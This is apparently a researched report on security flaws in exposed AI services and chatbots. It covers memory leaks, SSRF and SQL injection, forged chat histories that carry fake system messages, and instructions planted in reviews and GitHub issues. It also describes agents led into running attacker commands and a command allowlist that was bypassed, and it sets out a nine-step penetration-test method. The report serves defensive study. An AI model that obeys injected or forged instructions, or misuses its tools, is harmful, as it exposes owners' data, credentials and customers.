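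Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program that tries to read outside its allotted memory. According to Cyera's technical report, reproduced in GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the developers had bypassed that protection in the conversion code. The fix compares the description with the file's actual size before reading.

In Cyera's demonstration, three people chatted with a model while a fourth carried out the attack and recovered users' messages, the instructions given to other models, and the machine's environment variables, where owners often keep passwords and keys. Ollama doesn't store messages, but recent ones remain in memory for a while, so an open server with this flaw could expose them.

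Cyera also claims that an attacker could extract the server's entire working memory, which goes further than the demonstration. The demonstration file declared one million two-byte numbers, or about 2 megabytes. An attacker could ask for more or repeat the attack, but can't choose what lies next to the file in memory. The official record on GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, makes a more cautious claim, listing what the leaked memory "may include".

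Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed but gave no method. Six days after the advisory, longform.social compared two search engines and found 25,000 to 30,000, about a tenth as many. Even SentinelLABS's cumulative total was only 175,108. Cyera's estimate is closer to the 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues found across 15 different packages, but nothing establishes that it came from there. Cyera's estimate also includes servers that were safe because they already ran version 0.17.1, and nobody has published a count of those.

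Cyera also states that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, which both the CVE record and the documentation from Ollama contradict.

CISA marked the flaw's exploitation status as "none" on 4 May, 70 minutes after the record appeared, so the assessment can't establish what happened later. On 10 May, a forecasting system put the chance of attacks on the flaw within 30 days at about 0.1%, although the flaw's severity score was 9.1. Many owners would find the attack hard to notice because the stolen memory leaves the server as an ordinary model upload. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

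### LMDeploy: an image link into the internal network

LMDeploy runs models that can interpret images, and callers can supply those images as web links. Before version 0.12.3, the server did not check where a link led, so it was vulnerable to server-side request forgery. Machines that run large models often have broad permissions because they need to fetch models and training data from storage. An attacker who used the flaw to get temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service could therefore gain access to much of the owner's cloud account.

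Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy the company set up shortly after the flaw became public. One caller, who needed no login, sent ten requests in eight minutes. They tried the metadata service first, then a database on the same machine, then an outside callback service to check whether the server could reach the internet. They also requested the server's published list of functions, tried one that disconnects the machines sharing a model's work, and finally tested three more ports.

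Sysdig takes the disconnection request as evidence that the attacker understood how LMDeploy divides its work. But the caller had just requested the list of functions and sent an empty disconnection request, so they may only have been trying what they found there. Legitimate researchers also commonly use callback services, as GreyNoise had pointed out about similar traffic. The attempt to read cloud credentials makes a hostile purpose more likely, but the target was a decoy and yielded nothing of value.

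LMDeploy's protection turned out to be incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63764*, a later entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a version that checked the link it received but not the address that link redirected to. An attacker could supply a harmless-looking link to their own website, which would then redirect the server to an internal address. Owners who had already updated once would have needed to update again.

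### From disclosure to first attack

Sysdig measured 12 hours and 31 minutes between GitHub adding the LMDeploy flaw to its main advisory database and the first attack, and 36 hours and 7 minutes for LiteLLM. The developers had already published each advisory on their own project's page. Counted from then, the delays were about three and a half days for LMDeploy and more than five days for LiteLLM.

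Sysdig prefers the later starting point because security tools draw their alerts from the main database, and people rarely watch every project's page. This is reasonable for measuring how much warning most defenders had, but less suitable for measuring how fast attackers work, since an attacker interested in one product can watch its page. On the other hand, the measured times could be too long, because Sysdig can time only the attacks that reach its own sensors, and other servers may have been attacked earlier.

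In SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*, Clark says attackers took 23 days on average to exploit a flaw the year before, but "Today, we're measuring in hours." The recent cases support this only in part, because companies are more likely to write about fast attacks than slow ones. Attackers took about 20 hours to exploit CVE-2026-33017 in Langflow. But Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* reports that another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, became public in January 2026 and that VulnCheck saw the first attacks on it about seven months later. The average delay for that flaw and the three fast cases is over 50 days, while the median is a little over one day, so an average can be a poor guide to how long an owner has before attacks begin.

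Sysdig attributes much of the acceleration to generative AI. No attack code was public at the time, but the LMDeploy advisory named the affected file and the missing check, which would have been enough for a language model to write an attack. Sysdig's explanation is plausible, though a person could also have written those ten requests by hand from the same text. Clark found no sign that a language model directed the June attack on Langflow.

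If a company installs updates every 30 days and an advisory appears on a random day, the chance that the next update falls within 36 hours is 5%, and the chance that it falls within 12.5 hours is under 2%. Many owners will have longer than this, because the first recorded attack doesn't target every server, but they can't know that in advance. An owner who waits for an official listing starts even later. CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw 12 days after the first known attempt, and NVD published its entry the same day.

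CISA's deadlines have become short too. Agencies had three days to address the LiteLLM flaw, and NVD lists the same deadline for the Langflow flaw that CISA added on 4 August. By July, the catalogue was referring agencies to a newer directive, BOD 26-04, which requires them to assess whether each affected system is reachable from the internet. Internet exposure is a sensible basis for deciding what to patch first, because none of the fast attacks above could have reached a server that accepted connections only from inside the company.

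Routine updates still help. Ollama's developers had a fix on 25 February, 68 days before the CVE record appeared on 4 May, so anyone who updated in March or April was protected from the flaw before most people had heard of it. But the release didn't identify the change as a security fix, and Cyera's researchers had warned Ollama that owners wouldn't know it was urgent. An attacker who read the code changes could have worked out the flaw before the CVE record appeared.

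Installing an update also doesn't invalidate stolen credentials. If a proxy or model server was exposed while it had one of these flaws, its owner should replace the keys it held as well as install the fix.

### Are AI services the main external attack surface?

Some security companies now describe AI services as the main way for outside attackers to get into organisations. The Censys counts are strong evidence that the number of exposed AI services is growing quickly. Attackers have also turned to these services, as the rise from one exploited Langflow flaw to twelve shows. A successful attack can give access to an unusually large number of other systems, because a proxy such as LiteLLM stores credentials that a company would otherwise keep in several places.

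None of this shows that more break-ins start with AI services than with anything else. Testing that would require sorting all the break-ins in a given period by how the attacker first got in, for example through a stolen password, a phishing message, a flaw in a remote-access device or an exposed AI service. The four cases can't show what share of break-ins began with AI services, because the people who recorded the attacks were looking for attacks on AI software. A company that sets up Langflow decoys, for example, will mostly learn about attacks on Langflow.

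The closest thing to a comparison comes from the Raspberry Pi decoy that Kaspersky described. More than three quarters of the requests it received had nothing to do with AI and would presumably have reached any machine at that address. Requests are not break-ins, and a single decoy proves little, but attackers were clearly still pursuing ordinary targets.

Breach statistics could miss attacks on AI services, depending on the categories they use. If a thief used the LiteLLM flaw to steal a retailer's provider keys and then ran up charges with them, the retailer's investigators could record an exploited web flaw, the model provider could record stolen credentials, and a company survey on AI incidents could record an AI breach. All three descriptions would be accurate. A report without a category for AI services would place the case under web flaws or credentials, and its readers might conclude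 that AI had played no part.

Many cases would never appear in breach statistics. Breach-reporting laws usually concern personal data, and someone who only uses another person's model server hasn't necessarily taken any. The owner of an Ollama server at home may notice a slow computer or a higher electricity bill and never learn why. A company with a large bill from LLMjacking may settle it privately with the provider. Investigators can't trace an entry through a service that the security team didn't know existed. Clark notes that developers often set up model proxies without a security review.

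Other errors would make AI services look more important than they are. If an attacker enters through a remote-access device and later finds an internal model server, AI was involved in the breach but didn't provide the way in. An "AI breach" could also result from an old kind of flaw in a product that serves models. LiteLLM's flaw was SQL injection and LMDeploy's was a missing check on a web address, and investigators could reasonably count either as an ordinary web flaw. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell protection for AI systems and have an interest in defining "AI breach" broadly.

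The claim is therefore unproven for break-ins in general, but good evidence supports the narrower claim that AI services are a fast-growing target and that some hold enough credentials to make a single flaw very damaging. For an individual company, the general ranking matters less than what it has exposed. An unpatched LiteLLM proxy on the internet may be a company's most dangerous machine, but a company with no public AI services gains nothing from treating them as its main risk.

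## Researchers' tests of public chatbots and assistants

Most public evidence about the weaknesses of real chatbots comes from researchers who tested them, because breach statistics rarely record whether an attacker got in through a chatbot and decoy systems rarely imitate one. Some researchers got a model to act against its operator's instructions. More often, they found an ordinary web fault, such as a missing login or a guessable password, with little use of the model.

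### Ready-made chatbots on 10,417 websites

Many small businesses add a chatbot to their website by installing a plugin that displays a chat window and passes visitors' messages to a commercial model such as OpenAI's. In *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and colleagues examined 17 of these plugins. Seven were for WordPress, the most common software for building websites, and ten worked on any site. The researchers left out larger services such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to the same faults.

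To find websites that used the plugins, the researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text that each plugin leaves in a page's code. In August 2024, the archive covered 38.3 million domains, and 10,417 of them contained a plugin. By April 2025, the number of domains with a plugin had risen to 17,474. The researchers visited 200 of the sites and got replies from the chatbots on 125. Thirteen of the other chatbots had used up their OpenAI quota.

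The researchers also installed every plugin on their own test site and examined the traffic between the browser and the server, which is how they found the most important flaw.

### Forged conversation history

A model doesn't remember earlier messages, so the software around it has to supply the whole conversation each time. A plugin can store the conversation on a server or leave it in the visitor's browser, which then sends everything back with each new message. Keeping it in the browser requires no server storage, but visitors can rewrite the conversation before sending it.

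Eight of the 17 plugins accepted whatever chat history the browser sent. These eight were on about 8,000 of the websites. If the share of working chatbots found in the 200 visits holds for those sites, perhaps 5,000 of them had a working chatbot.

History forging is more powerful than typing a lie into the chat window because every message has a label showing whose it is. The main labels are "user" for the visitor, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies and "system" for the operator's instructions. Model providers train their models to give the operator's instructions the most weight. All eight plugins let a visitor forge assistant replies, and seven also let them forge system messages. With those seven, a visitor can claim to be the manager in a forged system message, and the model receives the claim as a statement from its operator instead of an unsupported claim from a user.

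Suppose the online shop's order assistant has this flaw. A visitor asks about order 5012, which belongs to someone else, and the assistant refuses. Before asking again, the visitor edits the conversation history that their browser sends, replacing the refusal with a reply in which the assistant confirms that it has checked their identity and that the order is theirs. They could also add a fake instruction from the shop saying that they are an employee testing the system. The model has no other record of the conversation to check this one against.

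The visitor can see the order only if the lookup tool lets the model decide who can see it. Either way, the shop would probably not notice, because none of the eight plugins showed forged messages in the owner's dashboard. Owners of three of the plugins could find the messages in their model provider's logs.

### How well forged messages worked

Kaya and colleagues used history forging to try to obtain the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) from 300 randomly chosen live websites that used the most popular plugin. Asking directly worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant reply on 55%. Together, the methods obtained prompts from 219 sites (73%). The researchers had no copies of the real prompts, so they judged each reply by whether it read like a system prompt, and a model could have made some up.

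The prompts had little value because about three quarters were minor variations on templates supplied by the plugin or published elsewhere. The test is therefore good evidence that forging can make a chatbot disobey, but it doesn't show much damage. The researchers let site owners opt out of the test but did not ask permission first.

The researchers tested more harmful attacks on a copy of a water bottle shop's chatbot. They tried to make it write computer code, which would let strangers use the owner's paid model for their own work. They also tried to make it misuse a notification tool by posting a malicious link to a channel that the whole company reads. They tested 11 models, ten times in each configuration.

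| Attacker's aim | Operator's instructions | Forged system message | Forged assistant reply | Ordinary message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | No firm limits | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Write code | Stay within the assigned role | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Write code | Stay within the role and never write code | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Post a malicious link | No firm limits | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Post a malicious link | Stay within the assigned role | 40% | 67% | 38% |
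| Post a malicious link | Stay within the role and never write code | 60% | 71% | 37% |

The column for forged system messages covers only the five OpenAI models, because Anthropic's and Google's models didn't accept extra system messages. The other two columns average all 11 models, which hides large differences between providers. An ordinary message got Google's models to post the link in every run, so forging added nothing. Ordinary messages almost never worked on OpenAI's models, but forging made the attack possible.

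Stricter instructions reduced the amount of free coding but did nothing to protect the notification tool. The success rate of forged system messages against the tool even rose from 30% to 60% under the strictest instructions. This increase came from two models that went from almost never posting the link to always posting it, so it may not hold for other models. The tool remained unprotected because the stricter wording limited the chatbot's role and tasks but left the tool instructions as easy to override as before. The operator had told the chatbot which channel to use and which topics to report there, and the attack replaced those instructions with new ones.

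All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The plugins' flaw, however, doesn't depend on the model. A better model may be harder to manipulate, but it still can't verify the conversation history the plugin sends it.

Kaya and colleagues told the plugins' developers about history forging in October 2024. By December, the developers of the most popular plugin had moved the history to their own server. They also added a ban on coding to the plugin's default instructions, which the researchers think was a response to abuse reported by customers. The developers of the second most popular plugin replied that some customers' workflows depend on altering messages, and only added a warning to the log. The other six plugins remained unfixed. In April 2025, the seven plugins that still allowed forging were on about 5,700 websites.

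### Instructions in customer reviews

A forged chat history affects only the attacker's own conversation, but indirect prompt injection, for example through a product review, can change what a chatbot tells other customers.

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the owner's website and use it to answer questions. They copied all the visible text on the researchers' test pages, including comments from strangers. The chatbot could therefore retrieve a review containing hidden instructions whenever a customer asked about that product, until someone removed the review.

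Kaya and colleagues tested chatbots on real websites without planting anything there. They chose 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin and found customer reviews on 36 of them. They asked those 36 shops' chatbots about complaints in existing reviews, and 13 replied with specific details. The true number may be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss other customers. The replies show that text from strangers reaches the model, but not that the model would obey instructions in it.

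In their own copy of the water-bottle shop, the researchers planted a review that told the chatbot to search the web for a competitor's products and show the results to the customer. The attack worked in 6% to 13% of runs when the software labelled the retrieved text as tool output, which models give little authority, and in 28% to 41% when it added the text to the end of the system prompt. Seven of the real plugins present retrieved text to the model as a system message, which gives a stranger's review the same authority as the shop's own instructions.

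The study also found that one plugin, on more than 130 websites, contacted OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser. Anyone who examined the page's traffic could copy the owner's OpenAI key and use it elsewhere at the owner's expense.

### Eurostar's chatbot

In June 2025, the security testing company Pen Test Partners reported a similar flaw in the website chatbot of the cross-Channel train operator Eurostar. Every request contained the whole conversation, according to Hackaday's *Great trains, not so great AI chatbot security* (2026), which credits the findings to Ross Donald. Unlike the plugins, Eurostar's server checked what visitors sent, but City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* explains that it properly checked only the newest message. A visitor could put a forbidden request in an earlier message and end with a harmless one.

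Pen Test Partners used this to obtain the chatbot's system prompt. The testers also found that the server didn't properly verify conversation and message IDs, and that they could make a script run inside the chat window. Such a script is harmless if it runs only in the attacker's own browser, but it becomes dangerous if another person opens the same conversation and it runs in theirs.

Researchers demonstrated a more serious version of this attack on Lena, Lenovo's customer service chatbot. They combined prompt injection with a script flaw, according to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025). This let them steal session cookies, which keep users logged in, and potentially reach company systems. Pen Test Partners did not show anything comparable at Eurostar.

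Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk, because a customer login protects it. mldangelo.pages.dev's *Eurostar chatbot analysis* criticizes the findings on related grounds, arguing that bypassing the checks on a public help chatbot with no tools only lets a visitor steer the model with different text, which is true of any language model. This fairly describes what the testers demonstrated.

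Pen Test Partners didn't try to open other people's conversations with Eurostar's chatbot, so its test can't establish whether the unverified ID numbers would have allowed it. A customer login protects bookings and account details, but customers may also type personal information into a public chat. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Pen Test Partners mainly warned that the flaws could become more serious if Eurostar later connected the chatbot to bookings or accounts.

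The two companies also disagree about how Eurostar handled the report. Pen Test Partners emailed the address in Eurostar's published disclosure policy on 11 June and again on 18 June, but received no answer. After nearly a month, it used LinkedIn to contact Eurostar's head of security, who directed it to the disclosure programme it had already used. Eurostar had changed or outsourced that programme in the meantime and had no record of the report. During the exchange, Eurostar accused the testers of blackmail.

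Eurostar says it addressed the issues promptly, which is hard to reconcile with this timeline unless the company counts from when it finally found the report. It had fixed the flaws by 22 December, when *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) described them.

### From an error page to millions of employee profiles

The security consultancy SRLabs examined an assistant that a large organisation had made available on the internet. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, describe a series of steps that never involved the model:

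1. The assistant's web page loaded a script file that contained the address of the server behind it.
2. The researchers sent that server a malformed request. The server was running in debug mode, a setting for developers that responds to an error with a detailed report. The report contained the assistant's system prompt and the administrator's username and password.
3. They used the password to log in to the administration panel, which required no further proof of identity. There they could read every conversation and uploaded file, and change how the assistant behaved.
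4. The panel also displayed users' login tokens for Microsoft's identity service. The tokens were still valid, and one allowed its holder to look up anyone in the organisation.
5. They made one sample request with the token and received complete profile data. The directory contained millions of accounts belonging to current and former employees.

Rehme and colleagues argue that assistants make such mistakes more damaging because they collect powerful credentials, such as those for documents, calendars and identity systems. That is plausible, although other web applications that let staff log in through Microsoft may store similar tokens. The researchers also say the administrator's password was weak enough to guess with a list of common passwords.

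SRLabs doesn't name the organisation, so outsiders can't check its account of the test or find out whether anyone else had seen the error page. The researchers call their work a routine review but don't mention having permission. They logged in with someone else's password and used an employee's token, which goes much further than reading a public page.

### Deloitte's document store

Deloitte's AI Assist for Customer retrieved information from a document store that outsiders could read or add to without logging in. MITRE's *Deloitte AI Assist for Customer unauthenticated RAG corpus read and write* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-57476, credits Karim El Labban of Zero Tolerance with finding the flaw. An attacker needed to know some additional parameters, which the record doesn't identify. Deloitte restricted access and began requiring a login on 25 March 2026.

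Being able to add documents may have been worse than being able to read them, because an attacker could have inserted false information for the assistant to repeat or instructions for the model to follow. Attackers can do something similar by planting a product review, but here they wouldn't have needed a page that accepts reviews. Getting in didn't require prompt injection, but the missing login could have led to it.

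Two related flaws had the same cause. One revealed configuration details that could have saved an attacker some work, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57474* (2026). The other let strangers add to the configuration, but the system never used the additions, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-57475 Detail*. Both scored 6.9 out of 10 on the newest severity scale, which measures how easy an attack is as well as how much harm it does. The document store flaw scored 6.3 because the extra parameters made the store harder to reach. An owner who ranked the three flaws by score alone would have fixed the flaw that allowed unused additions before the document store flaw.

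CISA marked the exploitation status of the document store flaw as "none" in June and again in July. Neither the record nor the entries for the related flaws describe what the documents contained, so it isn't clear what an attacker would have gained by stealing them.

### McDonald's hiring chatbot

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants chat with a bot named Olivia. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tested it for a few hours in June 2025. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, reports that they first tried prompt injection, which failed because Olivia seemed to choose from a list of prepared replies.

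They then noticed a login link for employees of Paradox.ai, the company that makes Olivia. They entered 123456 as both the username and the password, which gave them administrator access to a test restaurant. After applying for a job there, they saw that the page retrieved their application by requesting a record number around 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the server returned another applicant's name, contact details and a token for logging in as that person.

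Security testers call this kind of missing ownership check an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). Langflow had the same flaw, but its IDs were too long and random to guess, whereas an attacker could guess McHire's by counting down.

Carroll and Curry concluded that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. That figure appears to come from the record numbers, and the number of people was probably much smaller. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) states that most of the chat records weren't tied to a candidate and contained no personal data. The company has an interest in a low figure, but it can examine all the records, while the researchers downloaded only seven, five of which contained personal data. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's also cited the five records as a sign of the incident's limited effect. However, the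 count is low because the researchers chose to download so few records, and it doesn't show how much someone else could have taken.

The login stopped working less than two hours after the researchers reported it. Nobody had used the test account since 2019. Paradox.ai admits its penetration tests missed the fault in the record lookup.

Criminals did steal data from Paradox.ai that summer, but not through Olivia. Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware on a developer's personal device had collected hundreds of passwords at the end of June, including a login for the company's central sign-on system, with a cookie marked as valid until December. Someone had apparently also offered to sell remote access to the device. Paradox.ai replied that few of the passwords still worked. This theft received less attention than the 64 million records, although it gave criminals working credentials.

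### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built the assistant Lilli for its own staff, but outsiders could reach parts of it over the internet. The security startup CodeWall directed an AI agent at Lilli on 28 February 2026. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 API functions, 22 of which required no login.

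One of the 22 endpoints saved users' searches in a database. Lilli's developers had protected the content of each search against SQL injection, the same kind of attack that worked on LiteLLM, but not the names of the data fields, which the software pasted directly into a database command. The agent put its own commands in a field name and used the resulting error messages to work out the structure of the query. After 15 attempts, it began to receive live data.

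CodeWall writes that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole production database, including 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The database also held the instructions that determined how Lilli answered. An attacker who changed them might have altered the advice given to thousands of consultants, without touching Lilli's code. CodeWall doesn't report changing any of these instructions.

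McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. CodeWall lists what the agent could reach, while McKinsey reports only whether investigators found that anyone had accessed client information. CodeWall also reports that the agent read individual employees' search histories, which McKinsey may not count as client information. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a critical review of the claims, considers the vulnerability credible but points out that CodeWall provided no screenshots or other proof of the totals, which could be counts from the database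 rather than records the agent retrieved. This seems likely, because one query can count 46.5 million messages, while copying them through error messages would take far longer than two hours.

FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack* reports that the agent obtained the names of hundreds of thousands of documents, but not necessarily the documents themselves.

The same review questions whether CodeWall had permission. CodeWall's agent suggested McKinsey as a target and cited the firm's public disclosure policy, but neither company has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli. CodeWall published its account only nine days after finding the flaw, which left little time to find out whether anyone else had used it. McKinsey issued its statement two days later.

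### A flaw in Google's chatbot platform

Many companies build their chatbots on a shared platform such as Google's Dialogflow CX, so a flaw in the platform can affect them all. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes one in Code Blocks, a feature that lets developers add their own Python code to a chatbot. Google ran the Code Blocks from all the chatbots in a customer's project in one shared environment, so code from any one chatbot could overwrite the file that ran the other chatbots' code.

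An attacker with permission to edit one chatbot could therefore take over every chatbot in the project that used Code Blocks. Their replacement file could copy each conversation to an outside server or make the chatbot ask users to re-enter their passwords. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block so that the chatbot's settings looked normal, while the replacement file kept running in an environment that the chatbot's owner couldn't inspect.

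This flaw is less alarming than one a stranger could exploit, because an attacker needed edit permission. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) reports that nobody could exploit it remotely without a login, so a customer typing into the chat window couldn't have used it. The chatbots also shared an environment only within one project, so an attacker who controlled one company's chatbot could not use this flaw to reach another company's. The danger was greatest for companies that gave staff or contractors edit access to a single chatbot and assumed they could not reach the others.

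Varonis, a data security company, tested the attack only in its own Google Cloud account and reported it in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company knew of no indication that customers had been compromised (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*). This is only mildly reassuring, because Google's logs didn't record when the file was overwritten. They did record edits to the chatbots, so customers could look for an edit at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar address.

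### Sears's recorded conversations

A company can secure its chatbot and still expose what customers tell it. In early 2026, the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases on the internet with no password or encryption. They contained about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair business. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, Fowler (2026) counted 2.1 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million recordings of phone calls, many of them with an AI assistant named Samantha. The records included customers' names, home addresses, phone numbers and repair appointment details.

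Some recordings ran for up to four hours because the customer hadn't hung up, and they captured conversations unrelated to a repair. A company that keeps only the appointment details can't expose such conversations. In a later article, *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler describes the exposure as a basic security failure that let anyone with a web browser open the files.

The databases became inaccessible the day after Fowler reported them to Sears's parent company. He never learned whether Sears or a contractor ran them or how long they had been open. He also never learned whether anyone else had copied them. Only the owner's access records could show that, and nobody has published an analysis of them.

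### How the cases compare

Researchers publish successful tests far more often than failed ones. Carroll and Curry's failed prompt injection is public only because they later found another way in. Published cases therefore aren't a basis for estimating what share of chatbots are vulnerable. Kaya and colleagues' plugin study is an exception because they also counted the nine plugins that didn't allow history forging, but it covers only one part of the market.

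The same selection affects any comparison between ordinary web faults and faults in how models treat text. In these cases, ordinary web faults exposed the most data. One reason is that a missing login or ownership check can expose a whole database at once, while a chatbot with no tools can expose little. Another is that researchers can safely demonstrate a missing login by reading one record, but testing a planted review on a real shop would interfere with its customers. Researchers therefore mostly run such tests in the laboratory, where there is no real data to find. This may change as companies connect chatbots to more systems. By April 2025, Kaya and colleagues had found 144 chatbots with active tools among users of the most popular plugin, which had introduced tools only two months earlier.

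A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected McHire, Lilli or the assistant that SRLabs tested, because the researchers bypassed the model.

A researcher who reads one record has shown that a criminal could have read many, but not that any criminal did. The last column of the table lists publicly known misuse. In several cases nobody outside the company could have detected misuse, so "none known" does not rule it out.

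| Case | Entry point | Missing check | What an outsider could reach | Prompt injection needed? | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight plugins, forged history | Conversation sent by the browser | Whether earlier messages were genuine | System prompts, free use of the model, connected tools | Yes | Apparent reports of unwanted coding, not linked to forging |
| Fifteen plugins, website text | Customer reviews and comments | Whether text came from the owner or a stranger | The chatbot's answers to other customers | Yes | None known |
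| Eurostar | Conversation sent by the browser | Proper checks on all but the newest message | System prompt, scripts in the tester's own chat window | Yes, for the system prompt | None known |
| SRLabs' unnamed organisation | Error page | Debug mode left on, no second proof of identity for administrators | All conversations and files, millions of employee profiles | No | None reported |
| Deloitte | API | Login | Document store, for reading and adding | No | None known |
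| McHire | Staff login page | Strong password, ownership of each record | Applicants' contact details and chats | No, and an attempt failed | None known by this route |
| Lilli | API | Login on 22 functions, safe handling of field names | Chat messages, accounts and the assistant's instructions, according to CodeWall | No | McKinsey found no evidence of access to client data |
| Dialogflow CX | Chatbot editor, with edit permission | Separation between chatbots in a project | Conversations and replies of the project's other chatbots | No | None known |
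| Sears Home Services | Three databases | Password | About 3.7 million chat and call records | No | Unknown |

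## Penetration tests and scanners: how an exposed AI service is assessed

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses before an attacker finds them. In most published chatbot cases, outsiders examined a company's service without its help and reported whatever they came across. A tester who works for the owner can be more thorough, because the owner can supply test accounts, a list of tools and a spare copy of the service. Owners can also run scanners, which are programs that automatically look for known weaknesses. They cost much less than a tester's time, but in several studies most of their alerts were false.

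### An external assessment in nine steps

The sequence starts with checks that have clear answers and leaves prompt testing until late, because an attacker who finds an open database doesn't need prompt injection. Several of the tests come from *AI security testing*, a guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, which is a project of the security non-profit OWASP. The example is again the online shop's order assistant.

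1. **Scope and permission.** The shop and the tester agree in writing which addresses, accounts and methods the test covers, when it will happen, and whom to call if something breaks. The shop can't give permission for systems that belong to its chatbot supplier or model provider, so the tester has to ask them separately. Any part that stays off limits goes into the report, because OWASP AI Exchange counts an untested area as a finding in itself.
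2. **Inventory.** The tester looks for every service that strangers can reach, using the same address scans and hostname searches as researchers and attackers, and compares the result with the shop's own list. A service missing from that list is a finding even if it has a login, since probably nobody is updating it. Inventories also go out of date quickly. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found 464 live tool servers on the internet in one scan, and 193 of them had gone three days later.
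3. **Tests without a login.** The tester calls every function they can find without credentials, and not just the main chat path, because a key may protect only some paths. It is a finding if a stranger can read private data, change something or use a model that the shop meant to reserve for its customers. A public chatbot that answers a stranger's question about opening hours is working as intended.
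4. **Tests with two accounts.** The tester creates two customers with one order each, logs in as the first and requests the second's order, both through the chat and directly from the API. Any data from the second account is a finding, and no real customer's data is at risk. If the assistant uses retrieval, the tester also queries the search index with each customer's credentials. A restricted document that reaches the model is a finding even if the model declines to repeat it.
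5. **Trust in the browser.** The tester alters everything the browser sends, including the conversation history, the labels on messages and the customer's ID. It is a finding if the server acts on a forged value that it should have stored or checked itself.
6. **Tools and permissions.** With the shop's help, the tester lists the assistant's tools and the permissions behind each one. They then send tool calls straight to the tool server, without the model, to see whether it refuses the wrong ones. Findings include a call that succeeds for the wrong customer, a tool that the assistant doesn't need, and a database account that can change orders when it only has to read them.
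7. **Prompts.** The tester types attacks into the chat and plants others where the assistant will read them, such as a test review. They use the same model version, filters and tools as the live service, and try long conversations as well as single messages. A finding needs a consequence, such as disclosed data, an unwanted action or a script that runs in the customer's browser. The report gives the number of successes and attempts.
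8. **Cost and rate limits.** The tester sends long inputs, requests long answers and tries to make the assistant call its tools repeatedly, up to a spending limit agreed in advance. It is a finding if one caller can run up an unacceptable bill or slow the service for everyone else. Padilla left denial-of-service tests out for ethical reasons when testing live servers, but an owner can run them on a spare copy.
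9. **Detection.** The tester gives the shop a timed record of the whole test, and the shop compares it with its logs and alerts. An attack that left no record is a finding, as is an alert that nobody read. The tester also checks whether a manipulated agent can alter or suppress its own logs.

Once the shop has fixed the problems, the tester repeats the attacks that worked.

### IBM Research's tests of two agent products

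In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on two unnamed proprietary products.

The first product was an assistant that fixes bugs in code stored on GitHub. When a repository's owner puts a special tag on an issue (usually a bug report), the assistant copies the repository, looks for the cause and posts a suggested fix. The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and an isolated copy of the service, but they think a determined outsider could have learned much the same from the assistant's behaviour.

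The threat model covered two attackers. One could only read a repository and open issues, so had to wait for the owner to tag a malicious issue. The other had their own repository connected to the assistant and could also put malicious files in that repository.

An attacker in the weaker position could carry out both main attacks. In one, the attacker filed an issue with an invented error message. When the message didn't match the real code, the assistant often treated it as correct, and the attacker could get the assistant to edit its working copy to match it. Those edits influenced the repair the assistant recommended to the owner.

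In the other attack, the issue contained instructions to run commands, which the testers used to open a remote command line on the machine that hosted the assistant. From there they could reach internal cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the service. An outsider could therefore have used a bug report to reach private code belonging to people who had never seen the report.

The developers had relied on three protections, and each failed for a different reason.

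A repository owner can't meaningfully approve instructions they can't see. The developers argued that anyone who tags an issue consents to whatever the agent does next, but GitHub's text formatting lets a writer hide text from the displayed page. The owner saw an ordinary bug report, while the agent read the raw text, which included the attacker's instructions.

**Lists of permitted commands.** The assistant could run only approved commands, which the developers chose largely from those it used in benchmark tests. Two of them, common utilities for finding and editing files, have little-known features that run other programs. The developers blocked one of these features but missed others. The filter also did not check its list of banned commands once it recognised an approved one, so an attacker could attach a banned command to an approved one. OpenClaw's developers had much the same problem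 when they checked the text of each command.

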